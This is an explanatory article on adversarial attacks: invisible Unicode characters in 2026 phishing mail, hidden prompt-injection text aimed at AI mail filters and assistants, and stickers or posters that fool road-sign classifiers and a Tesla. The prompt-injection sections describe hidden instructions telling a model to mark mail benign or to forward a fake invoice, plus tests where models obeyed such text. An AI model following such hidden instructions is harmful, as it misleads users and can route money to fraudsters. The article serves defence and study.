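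In one part of the study, Kulal and colleagues had ChatGPT and Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, write about 300 phishing emails, then inspected them by hand and kept the 88 that were realistic enough. The small neural network with spelling correction caught all 88, but the set contained no legitimate emails, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

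## Invisible characters and hidden instructions in 2026 phishing mail

On 3 September 2026, Microsoft described a campaign that had sent millions of phishing emails between February and May with an invisible character inside financial keywords such as "funding". Unlike the visible misspellings that Kulal and colleagues tested, the altered words looked normal to recipients, who saw an ordinary offer of a business loan. But a filter that searched for "funding" might not find the word.

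### Why the filter and the reader get different text

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character (Ullrich, *Unicode*, 2025). A mail program turns these numbers into shapes on a screen, but some characters can be invisible. A soft hyphen, for example, marks where a long word may be split at the end of a line, and appears only if the word is split there. A filter usually works on the stored characters, while a person sees only the displayed text, so a sender can use invisible characters to change what the filter processes without changing what the person sees.

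Phishers have used invisible characters for years. In 2021 Microsoft reported phishing emails with soft hyphens inside keywords and extra letters shrunk to zero size. Kopriva's *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* describes a 2025 email with soft hyphens in both its subject line and its text.

The 2026 campaign used rarer characters called tags. These are an invisible copy of ASCII, the basic letters, digits and punctuation marks of English text. Their original purpose was to label the language of a text, but hardly anyone uses them for that now. Programs are supposed to display nothing for them. One reader argued in the comments under Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* that it would be safer to display them as gibberish, which would have defeated this trick.

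A simple keyword rule compares characters one by one, so a search for "funding" fails if the email has an invisible character between "fun" and "ding".

Invisible characters can also defeat classifiers that learn from examples. Many of these classifiers first split the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A classifier may have learned to associate the token "funding" with loan spam. If the word contains an invisible character, the classifier may split it into "fun", an unfamiliar symbol and "ding", none of which is closely associated with loans.

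Suppose a naive Bayes filter gives "funding" a weight of 1.5 and "loan" a weight of 1.0, and blocks every message that scores above 1.0. With both words intact, the message scores 2.5. If invisible characters split both words and the fragments have no weight, the score drops to 0 and the filter delivers the message. The unknown tokens in Hotoğlu and colleagues' test had much the same effect, but here the offer remains fully legible.

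### How Microsoft found the campaign

The Microsoft researchers found the loan spam while looking for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or document so that a language model treats it as an instruction. In January 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside had publicly shown that tag characters could hide such instructions from people, a technique researchers call ASCII smuggling (Robust Intelligence, 2024). To find it in email, Microsoft wrote a signature, which is a rule that searches for a specific pattern. The first version flagged every message that contained a tag character.

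The check for tag characters kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Each of these emoji is a base flag followed by tag characters that spell out a code for the country. With the flags excluded, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. These matches were few enough that an attack would stand out.

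On 8 February 2026 the signature matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The 8th was a Sunday, but the weekdays before it had been quiet too. The daily count passed 2.3 million on 11 February and peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The campaign almost stopped every weekend and then returned to full volume, which is typical of scheduled bulk mailing. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%. It dropped sharply again after 15 May, but smaller numbers of messages kept coming until at least mid-June.

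About 96% of the flagged mail came from senders with finance-themed domain names. Microsoft counted 148 of these domains on 9 February alone, and the 20 busiest were combinations of only 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". Nearly all the messages went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service, which made them look more like ordinary advertising. A filter can't block the service's servers without also blocking newsletters from its honest customers.

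The dates cover only the use of tag characters. Fortra, another security company, had documented the broader campaign before the senders adopted them, and the campaign continued after they stopped. A signature for one trick can stop matching new mail while the attack continues. The senders may also have changed their methods for some other reason, so the drop in May doesn't prove that the trick had stopped working.

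### Three ways to deal with the disguise

The most direct defence is normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same visible text to one form before a filter analyses it. For tag characters, this can mean simply deleting them. If $n$ is the normalisation step and $f$ the classifier, the filter computes $f(n(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. Whenever a plain message $x$ and its disguised version $x'$ normalise to the same text, they get the same result:

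$$n(x') = n(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(n(x')) = f(n(x)).$$

Normalisation's guarantee holds for any classifier, however easy it is to fool in other ways, but only against the characters that the normalisation covers. Spelling correction offers no such guarantee, because the corrector has to guess which word the sender meant. Microsoft warns that some filters may handle the more common invisible characters but overlook tag characters, so it advises operators to test their own systems.

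Deleting every tag character would also turn the flag of Wales into a plain black flag. A filter can avoid this by normalising only the copy it analyses and delivering the original. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes the use of invisible characters as difficult to mitigate. But that entry also covers scripts and other files, where cleaning up the text can be riskier than in a filter's copy of an email.

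Another defence is to analyse what the recipient would see. Microsoft's filter can take a picture of the message and extract the visible text with optical character recognition (OCR). Invisible characters and zero-size letters don't appear in the picture, so nobody has to list the invisible characters in advance. But rendering and reading an image takes more computing power than processing the text directly, and OCR makes mistakes.

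A filter can also treat the invisible characters as evidence of spam. If the toy filter normalises the text and adds 2.0 points for unexplained tag characters, the disguised loan offer scores 4.5 and the plain version 2.5, so the disguise makes the message easier to catch. This works only if the filter records the characters before it deletes them.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many attackers are using the trick. Most of the 21,000 matches on 8 February were probably harmless. If there were as many harmless matches the next day, about 98% of that day's matches belonged to the campaign. The same signature became much more accurate because the mail had changed.

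Blocking every match could stop too many legitimate messages on quiet days. If all 21,000 messages were legitimate, blocking them would by itself break Microsoft's limit of one false positive in 250,000, unless the service handled more than 5.25 billion legitimate messages that day. Combining the signature with other evidence, such as a finance-themed sender, makes more sense. Microsoft described this approach in 2021, saying that it weighted its rules so that several suspicious techniques together would trigger a response.

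### Did the disguise fail?

According to Microsoft, its filter flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that didn't directly depend on the tag characters. Some of these layers check the reputation of the sender, server and links, some look for forged senders or imitated brands, and others are machine-learning classifiers for spam and phishing. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concluded that the campaign had failed.

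The figure doesn't establish that. It comes from Microsoft, which sells the filter and hasn't published data that would let outsiders check it. A flagged message also may not have been blocked, since some filters send suspicious mail to a junk folder where the recipient can still open it.

A bigger problem is that Microsoft doesn't report how many of the same emails its filter would catch without the disguise. A hypothetical filter with three independent layers, each missing 10% of phishing emails, would miss only $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$ of them overall. If the disguise made the text layer miss 60%, the filter would miss $0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.6\%$. It would still flag over 99% of the messages, but six times as many would get through. On a day with 2.37 million messages, that would be about 14,200 instead of 2,370.

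Real layers aren't independent, and sending the mail through a reputable marketing service may have weakened several of them at once. Microsoft's general target for spam is also more than 99%, so we can't tell from this campaign's figure whether the disguise did nothing or helped considerably.

If the 99% figure also held on the peak day, the other layers missed at most about 23,700 messages that day, and the tag signature may have caught some of those. Microsoft doesn't report how many messages reached an inbox or how many recipients replied.

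ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system had given messages with invisible characters the same verdicts as plain versions, and that it treated heavy use of such characters as suspicious. This suggests that the disguise gained the senders little at the moderation stage. But both verdicts could have been wrong, and the campaign sent millions of emails through the service.

### Mail written for a language model

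Language models now help to filter mail, and assistants built on them summarise and sometimes forward messages, and draft replies. A model receives both its operator's instructions and the contents of an email as text, so it may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. An attacker can therefore hide text from the person and hope that the model will process it, instead of having to hide suspicious words from the model.

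Some attackers use prompt injection to change a filter's verdict. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice sent in September 2025, with hidden instructions for any language model to classify the email as benign. Scholten and Filar (2026), of the email security firm Sublime Security, wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection the company had seen in real attacks was meant to get a benign verdict.

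However, Sublime uses the term broadly. One of its examples contained no instruction, only hidden text from a legitimate newsletter. This is a good word attack, except that the added words are hidden, so the reader no longer has to look for the offer among them. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reported that the security company Barracuda had identified more than a million phishing emails with text added to mislead AI filters.

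According to Sublime Security, enough hidden newsletter text could get a phishing email past a filter if the other signs of fraud were weak. In Sublime's example they weren't, and its filter caught the message because of the imitated brand, urgent language, suspicious links and unfamiliar sender.

Other attackers target the AI assistant that handles mail after delivery. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious instructions hidden in harmless-looking emails. According to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026), the company described a campaign in October 2026 in which each message targeted both a person and an assistant. The person received what looked like internal mail, with a password-protected attachment that ordinary security checks have trouble inspecting. If the person ignored it, the hidden text was meant to make the assistant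 present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a more specific attempt that Sublime saw on 22 October. Fraudsters posed as company executives and sent financial controllers invoices for around $88,000, with a discount that was about to expire. They used tag characters in the message to hide an instruction to forward the invoice to an accounts payable address. An assistant that followed the instruction could have sent the fake invoice to someone who expects to receive invoices.

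### Attempts and successes

Neither of the October reports shows that an assistant obeyed the hidden text or that anyone lost money. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign it reported was. Sublime tested its message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it, and some included the text in a summary, which doesn't show that they would have forwarded the invoice.

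Other observers found many attempts but little success. A security researcher named Wescott told the news site IT Brew about "a few dozen" cases of hidden padding in one week, but added, "We did not see it work." Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports that such attacks made up less than 1% of the traffic Sublime saw. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. These companies all sell protection against such attacks, so they have little reason to play down the danger. But their counts could be too low, because a successful attack may leave no obvious trace for the victim.

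Controlled tests show that the attack can work. ReversingLabs describes one by the security company Forcepoint, whose researchers got an email summariser to follow hidden text instead of the visible message. Of the 1,009 characters the summariser received, the user could see only 537. Future Humanism's *Invisible Characters Can Hijack Your AI Agent* (2026) reports a larger test of five models, using instructions hidden in ordinary text. The models followed the instructions 0.1% to 16.9% of the time without software tools and up to 71.2% of the time with them. To steal money, an attacker who had fooled the model would still have to get past the permissions, payment checks and people between its output and a bank transfer.

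Normalisation helps here too, because it removes instructions written in tag characters before they reach the model. Comparing the stored text with the displayed text can reveal other hidden passages, though some legitimate emails also contain invisible text, for example to adjust spacing.

Removing everything invisible wouldn't stop every attack. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that a made-up email conversation misled a summariser using only visible text. No clean-up step can delete such text without also deleting ordinary mail. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* acknowledges that there is no complete technical solution.

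The remaining option is to limit what a misled assistant can do. An assistant that can only summarise mail may give its user bad information, but it can't forward an invoice. Barracuda recommends that a person approve every payment and every change to a supplier's details. This would also stop some frauds that fool the human recipient without involving AI.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026. If these were 99% of all the phishing emails sent to its users, another 77 million went undetected. Microsoft separately counts business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. It counted nearly 9 million of these attacks in April, 3.4 million in May and 3.9 million in June, and attributes the high number in April to a few large campaigns.

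These figures count attempts, which are a poor guide to losses, and so are the sums that fraudsters request. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports an August 2026 campaign of more than a million emails that requested payments of nearly $50,000 each. If every recipient had paid, the total would have been around $50 billion, but even one payment for every 10,000 emails would have brought in about $5 million. Small businesses are frequent targets because they often approve payments without checking them independently, as Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* explains, citing Australia's national cyber security agency.

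Many of these frauds contain little that a filter can detect. In each month from April to June, between 87% and 92% of first messages in business email compromise were general openers such as "Are you at your desk?" These messages have no suspicious words to disguise, and a filter that blocked them would also block genuine questions from colleagues. On 1 June one automated campaign reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Its emails passed the standard checks on the sender's domain and had no malicious links or attachments for a filter to find.

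A stricter filter would catch more of these messages, but it could also block legitimate mail about invoices, job offers or medical appointments.

Suppose a stricter threshold stops 500 more scam emails but also blocks 1,000 more legitimate ones. If one in 10,000 delivered scams leads to a loss of $50,000, each scam costs $5 on average, so the change saves $2,500. It is worthwhile only if a blocked legitimate email costs less than $2.50 on average. Scams may cost much more in a company's finance department, where a single fake invoice can be expensive, and blocked emails may cost much more at a business that gets most of its orders by email.

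## Stop signs altered with stickers and posters

A stop sign looks larger and appears at a slightly different angle with every metre a car travels towards it. Someone who alters the sign therefore can't know what image the car's camera will record, whereas someone who disguises an email knows exactly which characters the filter will receive. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether this changing view protects cars from adversarial road signs.

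### Why a change made for one image fails on the road

Small pixel changes can fool a classifier because each one pushes the score in the direction the attacker wants. Changes of +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01 to four neighbouring pixels cancel out if the camera moves back until the same area fills a single pixel, because that pixel records the average of the four. If the camera moves to one side, the changes land on different pixels, where they may push the score the other way. Printing also loses some of the changes, because a printer can't reproduce every colour.

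According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues were the first to show, in 2016, that adversarial examples can work in the physical world. They photographed printed images with a phone, but didn't vary the distance or angle.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one method, the object detector YOLO recognised 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it recognised 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration made almost no difference.

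Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misidentified an altered sign. In one case it mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames, but recognised it in all the others. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by using the majority result from recent frames.

The results were less reassuring than the paper's title. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack could cause few additional misses. One alteration, made to fool a sign classifier instead of the detector, worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres only 7% of the altered signs were recognised as stop signs, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues thought this was because the alteration's pattern was coarser. When neighbouring pixels all change in the same direction, averaging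 them doesn't cancel the change.

All three methods had also computed each alteration for a single image. Lu and colleagues asked whether an alteration could work from most distances and angles. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact."

### One alteration for many views

OpenAI soon produced a picture of a cat that a classifier misidentified at several sizes and angles, though the tampering was obvious. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) asked whether real road signs could be altered to do the same. Their study appeared at a leading computer vision conference in 2018 and became the best-known example of an attack on a sign classifier.

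Their method looks for one fixed alteration that works on average over many photographs. It minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\| + \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X}\Big[J\big(f(x_i + A_i(M\delta)),\, t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the alteration, and $M$ is a mask that confines it to certain parts of the sign. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the alteration small. The second, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

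The last term accounts for changes in viewing conditions. $X$ is a set of images of the sign taken at different distances and angles and in different light, and $x_i$ is one of them. $A_i$ rotates and scales the alteration to match the sign in that image. $J$ measures how far the output of the classifier $f$ is from the attacker's target class $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the images.

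Suppose there are only three images. An alteration made for the first image might have errors $J$ of 0.1, 3.0 and 2.9, which average 2.0. Another might have an error of 0.8 on all three. The search selects the second alteration because its average error is lower, even though its error on the first image is higher.

Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs as well as computer-generated changes in brightness and position, because they thought simulation alone would miss some physical effects. Even so, the search fits the alteration only to the conditions in the images used. If every image shows the sign in daylight, the alteration may not work at night.

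### The sticker tests

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers. They trained LISA-CNN on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of images of US road signs, and it classified 91% of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German collection in which they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. It correctly classified 95.7% of its test images and 99.4% of the researchers' own 181 photographs of stop signs.

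Researchers either covered a whole stop sign with a printed poster that looked like a slightly faded stop sign, or put black and white stickers on parts of a real one. They made some of the stickers resemble graffiti and others abstract art so that they would pass as ordinary vandalism.

For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they filmed with a phone from a car that started about 250 feet (76 metres) away and drove at up to 20 miles per hour. They then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier output the target label, a speed limit of 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

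| Classifier | Alteration | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti stickers | 66.7% | Not reported |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognised the unaltered stop sign every time, so its errors came from the alterations. The graffiti stickers failed to produce the intended wrong label in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. They worked at every greater distance, which is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues had found for most of their prints.

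The method also worked on other objects. In all 15 positions, LISA-CNN misclassified a right-turn sign with an altered arrow, and in 11 of them it chose the attackers' target class. A single sticker caused a widely used image classifier to label a microwave as a phone in nine out of ten photographs.

These are white-box results, and the researchers built both classifiers themselves. They also cropped every image by hand to match the framing of the images used to compute the alteration. With looser crops, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which could be dangerous even when the error isn't the one the attacker wanted.

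### Finding a sign in a street scene

The hand-cropping became the main point of dispute. A sign classifier takes an image that is mostly sign and assigns it one class. A detector takes the whole street scene, draws boxes around the objects it finds and names each one. A car needs a detector because nobody crops its images by hand.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported testing two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on images and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had shared with them. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as the real ones.

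Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why detectors might be harder to fool than classifiers. Closely cropping and resizing a sign before classifying it removes most of the variation in distance and angle that would affect an alteration on the road. A detector's boxes are often slightly off-centre, which shifts the pattern within them. The two sign classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which an attacker may have to change fewer pixels.

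The test showed that these signs don't fool those detectors. But Eykholt and colleagues had designed the signs for two other models, so it was a test of transfer and provides little evidence about signs designed for a detector. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, and called the question one "of the first importance".

Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) described altered signs of their own that misled both detectors, although the changes had to be large.

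*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review of the field, still echoed the October result, describing the sticker and poster signs as not currently dangerous to detectors. This was fair for the original signs, but by then other researchers had made signs designed to fool detectors.

### The first attacks on detectors

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, objected that even people would have had trouble seeing Lu, Sibai and Fabry's sign against its background. In their attack on Faster R-CNN, they altered only the red part of a printed stop sign and left the white lettering intact so that people could still read it. They too averaged over many simulated views.

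In one test, researchers made three strongly altered stop signs and photographed each indoors from 15 positions. The detector labeled one of them a person in 87% of its photographs. Less conspicuous versions worked much less often, and the fainter "person" sign was labeled a person in only 13%.

Chen and colleagues then drove towards the signs in a car park at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a real stop sign next to each altered one. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, and never did so for the other two altered signs, which were tested over 445 and 367 frames. Most often it reported nothing where the altered sign stood.

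An unaltered printed sign would have been a better control than a real one, because Lu and colleagues had found that a detector recognises an unaltered print later than a real sign. But poor printing is unlikely to explain why the detector missed the altered signs in almost every frame, including those taken at close range.

The signs worked poorly against other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on their indoor photographs. Six of the seven detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign designed to cause any error.

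Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their own method to YOLO v2, a newer version of YOLO. It divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. To hide a sign, an alteration must keep the detector from finding a stop sign in any of them. The researchers therefore replaced the classification error $J$ with the highest stop-sign probability in any box $b$:

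$$J_d = \max_b P_b(\text{stop sign}).$$

Early alterations failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers added random positions and rotations to their search for effective patterns. They also favoured smoother patterns, which worked from further away.

The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector failed to find the altered sign. The researchers designed the alterations for YOLO v2 and then tested whether they also worked on Faster R-CNN.

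| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

By 2018, researchers had shown that stickers and posters can hide a stop sign from a detector, at least when the attacker knows the detector. The percentages may overstate the attack's effect, because they count every frame without a detection and the study gives no figures for an unaltered sign.

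The videos also started only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds, so a driver or an automated system would have to react much earlier. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the attack would work on a complete driving system.

The researchers also tried an appearing attack, placing stickers on a wall and a cupboard to make YOLO v2 detect stop signs that weren't there. It did so in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, at distances of up to 10 feet. They called these results preliminary.

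### Generated signs in 2025

*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) went further with both hiding and appearing attacks, and tested them on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared that paper's appearing attack with a new one. Across 1,000 simulated scenes, the 2018 image fooled YOLO v3, the detector it was designed for, 98.6% of the time, but fooled seven other detectors only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time.

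The new attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to generate a picture from a written description, such as a sign with a ghost on it in place of the word "STOP". DiffSign then adjusts the picture until a surrogate detector, YOLO v5, detects a stop sign. In the same simulation, these pictures fooled the eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average. An earlier method that used the same descriptions but didn't adjust the pictures against a detector fooled them 15.3% of the time.

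For the outdoor tests, Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in different light. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall.

| Sign the detector should see | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| Speed limit 5 km/h | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

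The researchers also tested the posters on two production cars, which they didn't name. They drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, and the false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the runs. By contrast, earlier published attacks had mostly done poorly when Wang and colleagues retried them on commercial cars. But the result covers only two cars and two signs, a 5 km/h speed limit and a warning about children crossing. On the real cars, the researchers checked only the display. They tested braking only in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car brake in all ten runs.

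Commercial sign readers keep detected signs in memory, which makes it harder to hide a real sign. But this memory helps appearing attacks, which make the car detect a false sign, because the false sign may need to be detected only briefly.

To test whether people would be fooled too, Ma and colleagues showed pictures to 121 people and asked whether each one contained a real sign. For genuine stop signs 90% said yes, and for DiffSign's pictures 21% did. However, only 41% thought DiffSign's pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find the posters odd.

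A further test suggests why people and detectors disagree about these pictures. When the researchers left the word "STOP" out of the description, only 19% of people saw a stop sign, but the detector detected one in 82% of cases. When they left out the shape instead, the detector's figure fell to 62%. People seem to rely mainly on the word, and detectors more on shape and colour. If different detectors rely on the same features, that could help explain why the pictures transfer so well, although Ma and colleagues say the reasons remain poorly understood.

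None of the defences tested was a simple solution. One program that looks for suspicious areas in the image reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the sign reader then detected only 4% of genuine signs.

### Altered edges on small paper prints

In *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues tried to make an alteration inconspicuous by confining it to a narrow band along the edge of the sign, leaving the number or symbol in the middle untouched. The band covered less than 10% of the image on average. They tested the attack on four sign classifiers that were 97% to 99% accurate on unaltered images. When they edited image files directly, it reached peak success rates of 80% to 92%.

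For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 15 degrees. They cropped the photographs before classifying them. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the classifier it was designed for, and in 43.3% to 51.7% on the other three. All four classifiers had recognised the unaltered prints. But the team had picked the examples that transferred best in earlier tests, so a random selection would probably have succeeded less often.

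Small prints make testing cheap, but they cover only a small part of a car's approach. A 20-centimetre sign seen from 1.5 metres looks as large as a 60-centimetre sign seen from 4.5 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers the last 4.5 metres in about a third of a second. The success rate was already falling with distance within this range, so the test provides no evidence that the attack would work from 30 or 50 metres away. Ji and colleagues also cropped their photographs and tested only classifiers, so the objection Lu and colleagues raised in 2017 still applies.

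### Repeating a published attack

In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how easily someone else could carry out such an attack from its published description, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They chose a sign attack called GRAPHITE because it was well documented and its code was public, but the GRAPHITE paper left out important settings, and they had to fix errors in the code.

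Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version of the attack and tested it in simulation. The original study reported that the altered signs fooled the classifier in 77.5% of simulated views, and the new version fooled it in 75.4%. When they used a different set of simulated views, the rate fell to 55.0%. The alteration seems to have been fitted too closely to the conditions in the original search, which is a risk for any attack that averages over a fixed set of views.

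More realistic conditions reduced the success rate further. In another simulation, it dropped from 70% to 23% when the perspective changed strongly, and to between 7% and 18% when the researchers also rotated the patch slightly and changed the colour and brightness.

They also printed alterations on ordinary paper and stuck them on a real European stop sign in a laboratory. The attack was fairly robust to changes in lighting, but a small change in camera angle could decide whether it worked. They concluded that such attacks aren't easy to carry out on real roads without a lot of resources and knowledge.

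This was one attack, and the researchers had limited time. The averages also cover many combinations of signs and targets, some of which worked much better than others. A real attacker would need only one working combination and could choose the best.

Two years later, Ma and colleagues couldn't make a fair comparison with one earlier sign attack because its description left out the range of simulated views and other settings. They promised to publish their own code and pictures, which would let others check whether the 83.3% figure holds for other cameras and streets.

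Hamon and Junklewitz also point out that an attacker might do about as well by altering a sign at random, without any computation. The success rates in these studies don't rule that out, because the researchers compared their altered signs with clean ones or with other computed attacks. They didn't report how often the same number of randomly placed stickers would have caused an error.

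## An altered speed limit sign and its effect on the car

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the computer security company McAfee, describes how a single piece of tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign made a Tesla's camera read it as 85 mph. The car then began to accelerate towards 85. McAfee's researchers had started with carefully computed stickers before they used the tape. Their test showed the error's effect on the car's speed, while most earlier sign attacks had tested only the classifier or detector.

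### The test

The McAfee team first reproduced published sticker attacks on its own sign classifier, which was connected to a webcam. The classifier still recognised signs that were partly covered or had stickers in random places, but computed stickers fooled it. This result partly answers Hamon and Junklewitz's question about random alterations, although McAfee's post gives no error rates for them.

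The team then tried its stickers on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars' camera systems used the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance technology. The stickers fooled these systems almost immediately. The researchers then removed stickers to see how few they needed, and found that one short strip of black tape on the first digit was enough. The commercial camera was apparently easier to fool than the laboratory classifier, and anyone could have applied the tape without computing anything.

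The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the team made 125 runs with the Model X over four days, using several arrangements of stickers. With the single strip, the camera read 85 in 25 of 43 runs, or 58%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 72%. The Register gives no figure for the unaltered sign, but drivers would surely have noticed if the camera often read a clean 35 as 85.

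The tape affected the car's speed through Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for vehicles ahead. The driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruising speed to the limit the camera had read. A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that, after a misreading, the function set the wrong target speed every time. The trick seemed to work only the first time the driver switched the function on. FenderBender's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020) reports that the head of the team, Steve Povolny, couldn't explain why the order of steps mattered, because the software was proprietary.

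McAfee never let the car reach 85 mph, and in the demonstration the driver braked at about 50. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) states that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but that was the difference between the real limit of 35 mph and the false one of 85.

### How Tesla and Mobileye answered

McAfee informed both companies in the autumn of 2019. They showed interest but announced no plans to change the cars already on the road. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it wouldn't fix the problem in that generation of hardware. In *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, Stumpf (2020) estimated that around 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable. Other carmakers had also used the EyeQ3, but he found no sign that anyone had tried the trick on their cars.

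McAfee couldn't fool a newer car, a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, though it described its testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest models in 2020 didn't appear to read speed limit signs at all.

A Mobileye spokesperson also told Gizmodo that the company didn't regard this as an adversarial attack, since such stickers "can confuse a human eye". The objection has some force, because if people also read the altered 3 as an 8, the camera arguably isn't wrong.

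McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration, and Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* said that no sober person would misread it. Neither is a proper test of whether people misread the sign as the car did. That would require showing the sign to drivers briefly, from a realistic distance, and recording what they read.

Even a driver who misread the digit would probably hesitate, because 85 mph makes no sense on a road built for 35. The Tesla adopted the new limit without checking whether it suited the road. If the alteration is slight enough that a person might also misread the sign, dirt or wear could have a similar effect, so the manufacturer has a reliability problem whether or not anyone calls it an attack. Mobileye was equally dismissive of a projected sign that, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*, no human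 driver would have accepted.

Mobileye also argued, more convincingly, that it had designed the system to assist a human driver, and that autonomous vehicles would rely on other data too, such as maps compiled from many cars. This matters because the danger of a misread sign depends on what the car does next.

### From a misread sign to harm

In the simplest systems, the car only displays the limit. The driver can still read the sign, so a wrong display has no effect unless the driver trusts it over the sign. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the rules for intelligent speed assistance, requires the car's manual to state that the driver remains responsible for observing the real limit.

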